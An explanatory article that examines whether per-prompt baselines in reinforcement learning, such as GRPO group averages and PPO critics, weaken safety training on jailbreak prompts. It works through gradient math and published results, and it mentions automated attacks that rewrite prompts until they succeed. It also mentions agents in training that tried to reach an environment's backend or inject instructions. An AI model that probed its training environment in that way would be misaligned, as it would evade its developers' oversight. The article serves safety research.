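# Do per-prompt baselines weaken safety training on jailbreak prompts?

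## Per-prompt baselines and how safety training uses them

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of most chatbots and AI agents. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring system gives each answer a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Developers use it to improve models' mathematics and coding and to teach them to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and other harm. Safety training often includes jailbreak prompts, which people or other models write to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse.

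Most algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward before applying it, and the most popular ones estimate this baseline separately for each prompt. This has an odd effect on jailbreak prompts, where a harmful answer is penalized less the more often the model gives one. Suppose, here and throughout, that a harmful answer scores −1 and a safe one 0. If a prompt's harm rate (h), the probability that the current model's sampled answer is harmful, is 0.9, then the expected reward is −0.9. A harmful answer therefore receives a penalty of −1 − (−0.9) = −0.1. On a prompt with a harm rate of 0.1, the same answer would receive a penalty of −0.9.

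| Harm rate | Expected reward | Harmful answer, after subtraction | Safe answer, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

In the third column, the penalty shrinks to nearly zero where the model behaves worst. The weight on safe answers, in the last column, grows instead, so a safe answer to a jailbreak prompt, which had a raw score of 0, now has a large positive weight. Much of the disagreement is about whether strongly reinforcing rare safe answers makes up for only weakly penalizing common harmful ones.

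### From rewards to updates

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x, and its weights θ determine those probabilities. Sampling means drawing an answer at random according to these probabilities, so the same jailbreak prompt can produce a refusal on one draw and working instructions on the next. Training aims to raise the expected reward J(θ), the average score over prompts and sampled answers.

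Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are far too many possible answers. Policy-gradient methods estimate from samples which way to move the weights. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the standard expression, which in slightly simplified notation is:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. The term ∇ log π(y | x) points toward weights that make the answer y more probable, and the reward r(x, y) multiplies it. A positive reward moves the model toward the answer, a negative one moves it away, and a reward of zero has no effect. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, samples an answer to each prompt in a batch, multiplies each answer's gradient by its reward, averages the results,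 takes a small step in that direction and repeats.

When harmful answers score −1, safe answers score 0, and there is no baseline, only harmful answers update the model. Each has a weight of 1 in the update, whether or not the prompt is a jailbreak. Safe answers become more likely indirectly, because the probabilities must sum to one.

The weakness of REINFORCE is that its gradient estimate, though correct on average, can vary widely from one batch to the next. For example, if the rewards were recoded as 9 for a harmful answer and 10 for a safe one, the preference would be the same, but each update would strongly push up the probability of every sampled answer, including harmful ones. Safe answers would come out ahead only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward removes most of this shared push. The difference, r(x, y) − b(x), is called the advantage, and it replaces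 the reward as the weight on each sampled answer.

A baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer can reduce the noise without changing the expected gradient, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. Gong and colleagues add that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that reduces noise most is the expected reward for the prompt. Under those conditions, the −0.9 in the opening example is therefore the baseline that minimizes noise.

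### The learned critic and the group average

Trainers do not know the expected reward for a prompt, so they have to estimate it. Two methods dominate.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a learned critic, a separate network that predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far. The critic is usually another copy of the language model. It gives a new estimate at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the baseline can change partway through an answer. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each piece of text the model wrote, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and stops the update for that piece once the ratio leaves a set range in the intended direction. The drawback of PPO is its memory use. Lambert counts four models in a PPO run: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic.

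Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of G answers, scores them all, and takes their mean reward as the baseline. This is the group average. The rest of the algorithm stays close to PPO, including the limit on the ratio, but every token in an answer now gets the same advantage. In the standard version the advantage of answer i is

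Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Dividing by σ is group standardization. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − μ

If a jailbreak prompt gets seven harmful answers (reward −1) and one safe answer (reward 0), the group average is −0.875. Without dividing by the standard deviation (σ), each harmful answer has an advantage of −0.125 and the safe one has +0.875. Standard GRPO divides these by σ, about 0.33, which enlarges them to −0.38 and +2.65. This is a mixed group, meaning it has at least one safe and one harmful answer. In an all-harmful group, the average is −1 and every advantage is zero, so neither formula produces an update (implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero).

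A leave-one-out baseline compares each answer with the mean of the other G − 1 answers, so an answer's own reward doesn't affect its baseline. In the example, the harmful answers then get −0.143 and the safe one gets +1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the advantage under the plain group average is always (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, or seven eighths for a group of eight. Because this factor is the same for every prompt, a slightly higher learning rate cancels it, and it cannot be what weakens training on jailbreak prompts in particular.

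A bigger change is to compute the baseline over the whole batch. REINFORCE++, which *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) contrasts with PPO and GRPO, can subtract the mean reward across all the prompts in a batch. If that mean is −0.2, a harmful answer has an advantage of −0.8 whether it came from a jailbreak prompt or an easy one. The shrinking penalty in the table therefore comes from using per-prompt baselines, and other baselines need not produce it. Some developers use the batch for a different purpose, normalizing advantages over it instead of within each group so that a few very easy or very hard prompts do not dominate. In *Lecture 5* of his course, Lambert lists Magistral and MiMo, reasoning models from Mistral and Xiaomi, as examples.

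### How safety enters the reward

Safety training rarely uses harmful requests alone, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) shows this problem in a small setting. In its GRPO runs, the reward for each answer was a probability given by a safety judge model. Attack success fell sharply, but all 15 Llama checkpoints trained this way lost to the original model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a second reward term for helpfulness on benign and general prompts recovered most of the lost helpfulness.

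Developers of larger models build the same balance into their data. Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 21 kinds of task at once, including one that targets jailbreaks and another that targets needless refusals. To find jailbreak prompts, its team took an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and ran it on an early checkpoint that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They kept the rewritten prompts with high success rates. They therefore selected for high harm rates, the condition under which the penalty on a harmful answer shrinks. However, by the time the model trained on these prompts, it may have refused more of them than the early checkpoint did.

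The scores come from several sources, traditionally reward models, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia built pairs in which the worse answer was either an unsafe output, sometimes produced with jailbreak templates, or a refusal of a harmless request. A moderation classifier helped sort them. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to rate each answer for safety, utility and honesty. On harmful prompts, only the safety rating counted. On benign prompts, the reward was the lower of the safety rating and the average of all three, so that a safe but useless answer could not score well.

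Rewards can also come from fixed rules, but a fixed negative reward does not guarantee a negative advantage once a baseline is subtracted. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a tool-use run in which trying to reach the training environment's backend or inject instructions set the reward to −0.25. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward. If every attempt in a group had broken the rule, each would have scored −0.25 and had an advantage of zero. This differs from a fixed penalty in the full sense, which is a set negative reward used without subtracting the prompt's expected reward.

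### Which algorithms developers use

PPO came before GRPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces its use from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, which had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Llama 3, a year later, used no reinforcement learning of this kind. The use of group averages as baselines spread quickly after January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO at large scale, was released. By March 2026, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training methods, described PPO with a critic as the previously dominant approach and reported that recent work favors critic-free methods such as GRPO.

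Individual reports support this. Nemotron 3 Super used GRPO with 256 prompts per step and 16 answers to each. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) reports using GRPO with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers to each. The Nemotron 3.5 Super runs used CISPO, a relative of GRPO that caps the probability ratio without halting the update, and subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Of the nine publicly available models trained on mathematics that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used for comparison, six were trained with GRPO, two with PPO and one with leave-one-out averages. These nine models are a convenience sample, but they fit the same pattern.

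Some methods still use critics. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication of R1-style training, used plain PPO, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes VAPO, a newer method that suggests a well-trained critic can give finer and steadier estimates on long chains of reasoning.

For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train more than ten specialist models, then distilled them into a single model. That model learns to match the specialists' output probabilities on answers it writes itself. This distillation replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used before. Lambert and Timbers find the same pattern in MiMo Flash v2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, though not in Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5. In models trained this way, a weakness in GRPO would affect the specialists first and reach the released model through them.

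Most of this evidence concerns mathematics, code and tool use. For safety, Chen and colleagues call GRPO widely used, and the jailbreak tasks in Nemotron 3 Super are a documented case in a large model. All of the evidence comes from developers and researchers who publish their recipes, so it doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use for safety training in their closed models.

### Three questions and three positions

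Whether per-prompt baselines weaken safety training is really three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Safety pressure is the size of the expected update that lowers the harm rate on a given prompt. The expected update averages over all the answers the model might give, including safe ones, which have a weight of +0.9, so the small penalty on harmful answers does not by itself make the update small.

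Real training uses a handful of samples rather than that average, so the update could shrink even if the expected update does not. At a harm rate of 0.9, eight independent answers are all harmful with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and GRPO then has no difference in scores to learn from. Some developers discard groups in which every answer gets the same score, as Lambert reports of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

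It also matters whether either effect is worse on jailbreaks than on other prompts. A mathematics problem that the model fails nine times in ten produces the same advantages as the jailbreak prompt in the opening example. Either effect would be worse on jailbreaks only if their harm rates are closer to 1 than failure rates on other prompts, or if something else about jailbreaks makes lost updates more damaging.

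On one view, per-prompt baselines leave the pressure toward safe answers unchanged, because any reduction in the penalty on harmful answers is matched by extra weight on safe ones. Chen and colleagues argue that group averages lose the safety signal on the hardest prompts, where a sampled group often contains no safe answer. Others would measure harm against a fixed standard, so that an answer cannot earn a positive advantage merely by being less harmful than the rest of its group. That standard could be a fixed penalty or a cost model, which is a separate model that scores harm, with zero marking the border between safe and unsafe.

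## The case that baselines leave safety pressure unchanged

The view that per-prompt baselines do no damage starts from a short proof. Take a single prompt x and subtract some number b(x) from the reward of every answer to it. This adds one term to the expected gradient for that prompt:

−b(x) · E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The average runs over answers that the model itself samples, so each answer counts in proportion to its probability. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, and the probabilities cancel:

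E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ] = Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities add up to one whatever the model's weights are. The gradient of that total is therefore zero, so the extra term is zero whether b(x) is −0.9, zero or a thousand.

Han and Hu (2026) state in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the proof needs the baseline, for a given prompt, to be independent of the answer whose reward it adjusts. A leave-one-out average meets this condition because the model samples the answers in a group independently. A learned critic meets it too, because its estimate at each step does not depend on the next token, so the same cancellation works token by token.

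The plain group average does not quite meet the condition, because it includes the reward of the answer being scored. The other G − 1 rewards in the average do not affect the expected gradient, by the proof above. Subtracting the answer's own reward divided by G leaves (G − 1)/G of the expected gradient, as Gong and colleagues also report. Plain advantages equal leave-one-out advantages multiplied by this same factor, which applies equally to every prompt.

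The result covers subtraction only. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, rescales different prompts by different amounts and needs separate treatment. Another complication is that the software that generates answers often assigns slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, or runs on slightly older weights. Trainers correct for the mismatch by multiplying each term by the ratio of the two probabilities, and they usually cap or clip that ratio so it doesn't grow too large. Han and Hu prove that with a ratio regularized in this way, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected gradient. Subtracting a group average removes this bias when the ratio applies to whole answers, but some generally remains when it applies token by token, as in PPO and GRPO. The bias is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, so it should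 be small in runs that keep them close.

### A prompt with two possible answers

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a jailbreak prompt, one harmful and one safe. It assigns each answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. Lowering the harmful answer's logit lowers the harm rate, so the gradient with respect to that logit is a simple measure of safety pressure.

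Raising the harmful logit changes the harmful answer's log-probability at a rate of 1 − h and the safe answer's at a rate of −h. When h = 0.9, these rates are 0.1 and −0.9. Each answer contributes its probability times its weight times its rate to the expected gradient.

Without a baseline, the harmful answer has a weight of −1 and the safe one a weight of 0:

0.9 × (−1) × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 × (−0.9) = −0.09

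With the expected reward of −0.9 as the baseline, the weights become −0.1 and +0.9:

0.9 × (−0.1) × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.009 − 0.081 = −0.09

The total is −h(1 − h) in both cases. The baseline only changes which answers it comes from.

| Harm rate | From penalizing harmful answers | From rewarding safe answers | Total with baseline | Total without baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.081 | −0.009 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
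| 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | −0.009 | −0.081 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.99 | −0.0001 | −0.0098 | −0.0099 | −0.0099 |

With a per-prompt baseline, the share of the safety pressure that comes from rewarding safe answers equals the prompt's harm rate. On an easy prompt, where the harm rate is low, training mostly punishes harmful answers. On a jailbreak prompt with a harm rate of 0.9, 90% of the pressure comes from rewarding the 10% of answers that are safe.

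The calculation also shows why the vanishing penalty looks worse than it is. At a harm rate of 0.99, restoring the full penalty of −1 on a harmful answer adds very little pressure, because the penalty is multiplied by the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with its logit, which is only 0.01. The rate is this low because the harmful answer already has nearly all the probability, and a small change in its logit barely alters that.

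A similar calculation covers groups in which every answer is harmful. If K of eight sampled answers are harmful, subtracting the group average gives a gradient of −K(8 − K)/64 on the harmful logit. This is zero when all eight are harmful, about −0.11 when seven are and about −0.19 when six are. At a harm rate of 0.9, the average over all groups, including the 43% that are all-harmful, is −0.079, exactly seven eighths of −0.09. The larger gradients from mixed groups offset the zeros from all-harmful ones. A finite run with noisy samples may not match this average.

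### Why the pressure is weak with or without a baseline

The last column of the table still shows a problem for safety training, because the expected push on the harmful logit at a harm rate of 0.99 is about 1/25 of what it is at 0.5. Defenders of baselines accept this, but they say it happens because nearly all of the model's answers get the same reward.

Han and Hu express the gradient as a covariance between the reward and ∇ log π, which measures how much the two vary together. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the leave-one-out version as an average over pairs of answers in a group, where each term contains the difference between the two rewards. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither expression. If nearly every answer scores −1, however, the rewards vary little, and both expressions are close to zero.

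Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this for language models. Their Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on the size of the expected gradient for any single prompt:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ(x)^(2/3)

V(x) is the expected reward for the prompt, and L is the length of the output. The factor γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to changes in its weights. σ(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over all the answers the model might give, not just one group. As σ(x) approaches zero, the gradient must too, however low the expected reward is.

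With a softmax, training raises the expected reward by moving probability from worse answers to better ones. If all the likely answers have the same reward, moving probability among them doesn't raise the expected reward, and a better but rare answer has too little probability to contribute much. Answers can have the same reward even when they are worded very differently. If a model can write a thousand different sets of working instructions for the same crime, all scoring −1, its reward barely varies on that prompt.

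With rewards of −1 and 0, σ(x) is √(h(1 − h)), which is 0.5 at a harm rate of 0.5, 0.3 at 0.9 and about 0.03 at 0.999. As the harm rate rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the ceiling on the gradient falls about sixfold, while the actual gradient in the two-answer example falls 250-fold, so the ceiling is loose. It implies that pressure must disappear as the harm rate approaches 1, but not how much is left at a particular harm rate.

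The theorem extends to PPO, where the ceiling has a second term proportional to the distance between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. That distance is zero at the start of each PPO iteration and usually stays small, so PPO's gradient also nearly vanishes on prompts with little reward variation. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam do not solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, and these prompts still contribute little to it compared with the others.

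### Evidence from training runs

Razin and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 and T5-base with PPO on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many inputs on which the model's outputs, before fine-tuning, earned low rewards with almost no variation. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. The model often continued the text instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs earned about the same low reward. The average training reward on NarrativeQA was 0.11 before PPO and 0.10 after it. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on reference answers, raised it to 0.49. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews where few inputs had this problem, PPO reached 0.89 and supervised fine-tuning reached 0.88.

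The pattern also held for individual inputs. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial reward variation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised training. Reinforcement learning mostly changed the average reward on inputs whose rewards already varied.

An obvious alternative explanation for these results is that PPO never sampled a good answer. To rule this out, the researchers built small image and sentence-pair classification tasks in which they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. For a tenth of the examples, they then made a label outside that set the only correct one, so that nearly all of the model's likely outputs earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time,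 while supervised training learned them quickly. The result was the same when the reward for a wrong label was 0.5 instead of −1, which gave these examples a fairly high expected reward from the start.

Because this experiment used exact gradients, any baseline that depends only on the input would have cancelled completely and could not have helped. In an accompanying analysis of a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs to make the correct label the most likely one grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while the time supervised training needs grows no faster than log(1/σ).

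On NarrativeQA, the researchers tried the usual remedies for slow training: learning rates ten, a hundred and a thousand times higher, more random sampling, and a bonus for varied outputs. All of these settings ended with a lower training reward than the default. Supervised training followed by PPO reached 0.54. Supervised training on just 1% of the inputs, for 40% of the usual number of steps, was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised phase.

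These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, tasks unrelated to refusing harmful requests, and rewards that mostly measured overlap with a reference text. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, comes closer to ordinary chatbot training. It proves that when the reward varies little across the model's likely answers, averaged over the training prompts, the expected reward can only rise slowly. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

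The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with leave-one-out baselines and a range of reward models. After one pass through the data, the correlation between initial reward variance and improvement in the training reward was 0.98. A reward model that ranked answers perfectly but gave them all similar scores produced slower progress than less accurate ones whose scores varied more. Further runs used Llama 3.2 models of up to 3 billion parameters, and some used GRPO.

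This supports the idea that variation in reward drives learning, and does so with algorithms closer to those used today. It is less direct evidence about jailbreaks, because the researchers changed the variance by swapping reward models rather than by choosing prompts with high harm rates. Prompts also share the model's weights, so updates on other prompts can lower a jailbreak prompt's harm rate. The 2023 theorem limits only the improvement that comes from training on the jailbreak prompt itself.

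### Rewards have no natural zero

Critics of per-prompt baselines often treat the raw penalty of −1 as the true one and the −0.1 left after subtraction as a diluted version. The reply is that "no baseline" is also a choice of baseline. Suppose a developer scores safe answers +1 and harmful answers 0, instead of 0 and −1. The preference is the same, and so is the gap between the scores. Without a baseline, though, a harmful answer now has a weight of zero on every prompt, and all the pressure comes from rewarding safe ones. In the two-answer example this gives

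0.1 × (+1) × (−0.9) = −0.09

which is the same total again. If a vanishing penalty were a problem in itself, then this harmless-looking change of scale would remove the penalty for harm from the entire training set. The weight on a harmful answer, taken alone, is not a measure of how strongly training discourages it.

The argument is stronger for reward models that developers train on pairs of answers, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Nano. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

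P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = sigmoid( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) )

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount C(x) to both leaves the probability unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that preference data therefore cannot determine C(x), which may differ for every prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives a harmful answer +2 and a refusal +3 on one jailbreak prompt, and −5 and −4 on another. The refusal scores one point higher on both prompts, but training without a baseline would reinforce the harmful answer on the first and heavily penalize even the refusal on the second. The average effect would still be correct, but each update would include a large push shared by both responses, which a baseline would remove.

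Training can fix the level C(x). *Helping or Herding?* does this so that it can combine several reward models, because taking the lowest or median score is meaningless if each model has a different C(x). It adds a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. This convention is useful, but it places zero near the midpoint of each pair regardless of safety, so if both answers are harmful, the less harmful one will tend to get a positive score.

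Shifting all of a prompt's rewards by the same amount also leaves the best policy unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for the common setup where training maximizes reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. The updates along the way can still differ. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) argues that PPO's updates change when the reward shifts by a different constant on each prompt, unlike those of methods that compare answers directly. A critic that has learned the shift would subtract it, so the problem is most likely while the critic is still inaccurate.

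Some rewards do have a meaningful overall level. *Poolwise* (2026) explains that this is true of a reward model that learns to reproduce numerical ratings, because it is penalized for getting the level on a prompt wrong. It is also true of a safety judge that outputs a probability of harm, and of cost models, which have a fixed zero. The argument from preference data does not apply to these rewards, but the proof still does. Even a meaningful zero has no effect on the expected gradient as long as training simply maximizes average reward. To use that zero, a developer would have to change the objective, not just remove the baseline.

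### What follows for jailbreak prompts

If this position is right, removing the per-prompt baseline should not help on prompts that the model nearly always answers harmfully, because the expected pressure on them is equally weak without it. Training on safe answers from another source should help, because supervised training does not rely on the model producing such answers often. In the two-answer example, supervised training on the safe answer pushes the harmful logit by −h. At a harm rate of 0.99, that push is −0.99, a hundred times the push from reinforcement learning.

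The GRUE results support the prediction about supplying answers, at least for small models and ordinary text tasks. The closest evidence on the prediction about baselines comes from mathematics. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) compared GRPO with REINFORCE without a baseline, scoring correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. When all four sampled answers to a problem were wrong, GRPO made no update, while REINFORCE applied the full penalty to each answer. REINFORCE did worse overall, although it should have had an advantage if full penalties helped models learn from hard prompts. It averaged 53.9% accuracy against GRPO's 56.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 24.2% against 28.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

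The researchers then changed one component at a time on the Llama model. Dropping problems with only wrong answers gave REINFORCE its largest gain in reward, which suggests that the raw penalties were hurting training. They argue that GRPO's main strength is that it ignores such problems. This cannot be the full explanation, because subtracting the group average from REINFORCE's rewards also cancels the update on those problems, yet that change alone brought no improvement.

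These results may not carry over to safety. The comparison measured performance across all problems, not separately on the ones the model always failed, so full penalties hurt overall performance but could still have helped on the hardest problems. Pushing down a wrong answer in mathematics also tends to move probability to other wrong answers, since there are so many of them. If a model has already learned to refuse, the probability may move to a refusal instead, and pushing down harmful answers to a jailbreak prompt could work better than these results suggest.

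## The case that group averages lose the safety signal on jailbreaks

A training run visits each jailbreak prompt a limited number of times and samples only a few answers per visit. Critics of group averages base their argument on what happens in those visits rather than on the expected gradient. Chen and colleagues argue that on the prompts where a model behaves worst, most visits provide no information about safety, so other parts of the training objective dominate.

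### How often a group is mixed

The first of their two theorems is a count. If a group has G independent answers and each is harmful with probability h, all of them are harmful with probability h^G and all are safe with probability (1 − h)^G. The remaining probability is that of a mixed group:

P(mixed) = 1 − h^G − (1 − h)^G

| Harm rate | All-harmful, G = 8 | All-safe, G = 8 | Mixed, G = 8 | Mixed, G = 16 |
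|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 0% | 43% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 43% | about 0% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 92% | about 0% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | about 0% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Only mixed groups produce a reward-driven update. When a prompt's harm rate is 0.99, a trainer sampling eight answers per visit needs 13 visits on average to get a mixed group. If the run passes over its data three times and the harm rate stays the same, the prompt has a 79% chance of never producing one. Larger groups help slowly, since a group needs 69 answers to have an even chance of being mixed.

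Every advantage is zero when a group's responses are all harmful and also when they are all safe, so the algorithm treats both groups the same way. This is reasonable for the all-safe group, since the model already does what the trainer wants, but it means that all-harmful groups provide no safety signal on the prompts where the model has the most left to learn.

Chen and colleagues expect this to get worse as training goes on. Reasoning models write varied chains of thought, but later training makes their behavior more consistent, so their answers to a given prompt tend to be all safe or all harmful. An average harm rate can hide this. If half the prompts in a dataset have a harm rate of 0.01 and the other half 0.99, the average is 0.5, but only 8% of groups of eight contain both safe and harmful answers. If every prompt had a harm rate of 0.5, 99% of groups would be mixed. The theorem proves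 only that mixed groups disappear as a prompt's harm rate approaches 0 or 1. How many jailbreak prompts end up near 1 has to be measured, though about half the groups in the team's preliminary GRPO runs were all-harmful.

The same formula applies to any task with two possible scores. Bay and Yearick applied it to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The formula predicts that 44% of groups of eight answers are uniform, meaning every answer has the same score. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. With 64 answers per group, the predicted share is still 17%, partly because the model solved 7% of the problems every time and never solved another 4%.

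A reward model that rates safety on a continuous scale rarely gives eight answers exactly the same score, so a group of eight harmful answers can still produce an update. Chen and colleagues point out that some of these harmful answers then receive positive advantages because they scored above the group's average.

### What the entropy bonus does when rewards are equal

GRPO implementations often add two terms to the reward. A KL penalty charges the model for moving away from a frozen reference copy, and an entropy bonus pays it for spreading probability over many different answers, which encourages exploration. Neither depends on whether an answer is harmful. In an all-harmful group the advantages are zero, so these terms are all that is left:

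−λ_KL · D(π ‖ π_ref) + λ_H · H(π)

D measures the distance from the reference model π_ref, H is the entropy, and the two λ coefficients set the strength of each term. The second theorem of Chen and colleagues gives the policy that maximizes this expression:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

When both coefficients are positive, α lies between 0 and 1, and raising probabilities to such a power brings them closer together. The team set both coefficients to 1.0 in its GRPO runs, which makes α one half. The formula then takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model gives four harmful answers probabilities of 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%, the new probabilities are 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%. The model produces a wider range of harmful answers and is no safer.

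This matches what happened in the team's training runs. On difficult prompts, harmful answers stayed common under GRPO, and their semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning, rose throughout training.

The theorem considers one prompt in isolation and assumes that every answer the model can give is harmful and earns the same reward. The proof leaves out all other answers and rescales the probabilities of the harmful ones to sum to one. This fixes the harm rate at 100% both before and after training, so the theorem can explain why harmful answers become more varied but not why they persist.

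Dropping the assumption can reverse the conclusion. If the reference model gives one harmful answer a probability of 99% and one safe answer 1%, the same square-root rule raises the safe answer's probability to 9%. If the 99% is instead spread evenly over 990 different harmful answers, the safe answer's probability falls to 0.3%. The entropy bonus favors whichever kind of answer comes in more versions. A model that refuses in a stock sentence but complies in hundreds of different ways would be closer to the second case.

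The result also does not depend on the group average. If every reachable answer scores −1, the expected reward is −1 whatever the model does, and the same policy is optimal with a group average, a learned critic or no baseline. The danger comes from combining a strong entropy bonus with rewards that do not vary. With no entropy bonus, α is 1 and the formula returns the reference model. The team ran no ablation without the bonus, so its runs do not show that the bonus caused the growing variety.

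### A safety run in which GRPO did not learn

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation for a failed experiment. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, safer. The model showed no learning when they trained it with GRPO on 30 prompts, half harmful and half benign, so they enlarged the set to 1,000. In exploratory runs, 15.4% of the original model's responses were unsafe, compared with 21.3% after training on 30 prompts and 15.2% after training on 1,000.

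Their explanation is that too many groups had identical rewards. The run used 30 prompts, with eight prompts per step for 300 steps, so each prompt came up about 80 times. Once all eight answers to a prompt scored the same, that prompt stopped contributing to the updates, and the few prompts that still had mixed scores dominated them.

Their worked example, however, is the harmless kind of uniform group. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, so all eight answers could easily be refusals that earned full marks. They added this instruction because the model might otherwise answer difficult prompts unsafely every time, leaving nothing to compare. They also acknowledge that they did not report the share of groups with zero advantage, so they explain the failure without having measured its cause.

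Other results in the same study suggest that uniform groups were not the only problem. The run on 1,000 prompts reached the highest average training reward of the three methods compared, yet its unsafe rate barely differed from the original model's when the researchers removed the safety instruction for testing. The model may have learned to behave well mainly when told to. The researchers also tried evolution strategies, a method that scores randomly altered copies of the model, so a tie among answers to one prompt does not cancel the signal. With the plain version, the unsafe rate went from 15.4% to 13.8%, a difference within the range of chance. A version that also pulled the weights back toward their starting values reached 9.9%.

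### The bias inside mixed groups

A separate criticism concerns mixed groups, the only ones that produce an update. For these groups, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the advantage computed from the group with the advantage an answer would get if the trainer knew the prompt's true expected reward. The paper covers mathematics problems with right and wrong answers, but the algebra is the same for safe and harmful answers.

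A jailbreak prompt with a harm rate of 0.99 has a true expected reward of −0.99. If one answer in a group of eight is safe, the group average is −0.875.

| Answer | Advantage with the true expected reward | Advantage in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +0.99 | +0.875 |
| Harmful | −0.01 | −0.125 |

The group average is too high because a mixed group of eight must contain at least one safe answer, so at most 7/8 of its answers can be harmful. When the true harm rate is above 7/8, the average therefore understates the advantage of every answer in every mixed group. The share of harmful answers in mixed groups of eight averages 0.82 when the true harm rate is 0.9, and 0.87 when it is 0.99. The average error is at most 1/G for a group of G answers, which is 0.125 for a group of eight and about 0.06 for a group of sixteen.

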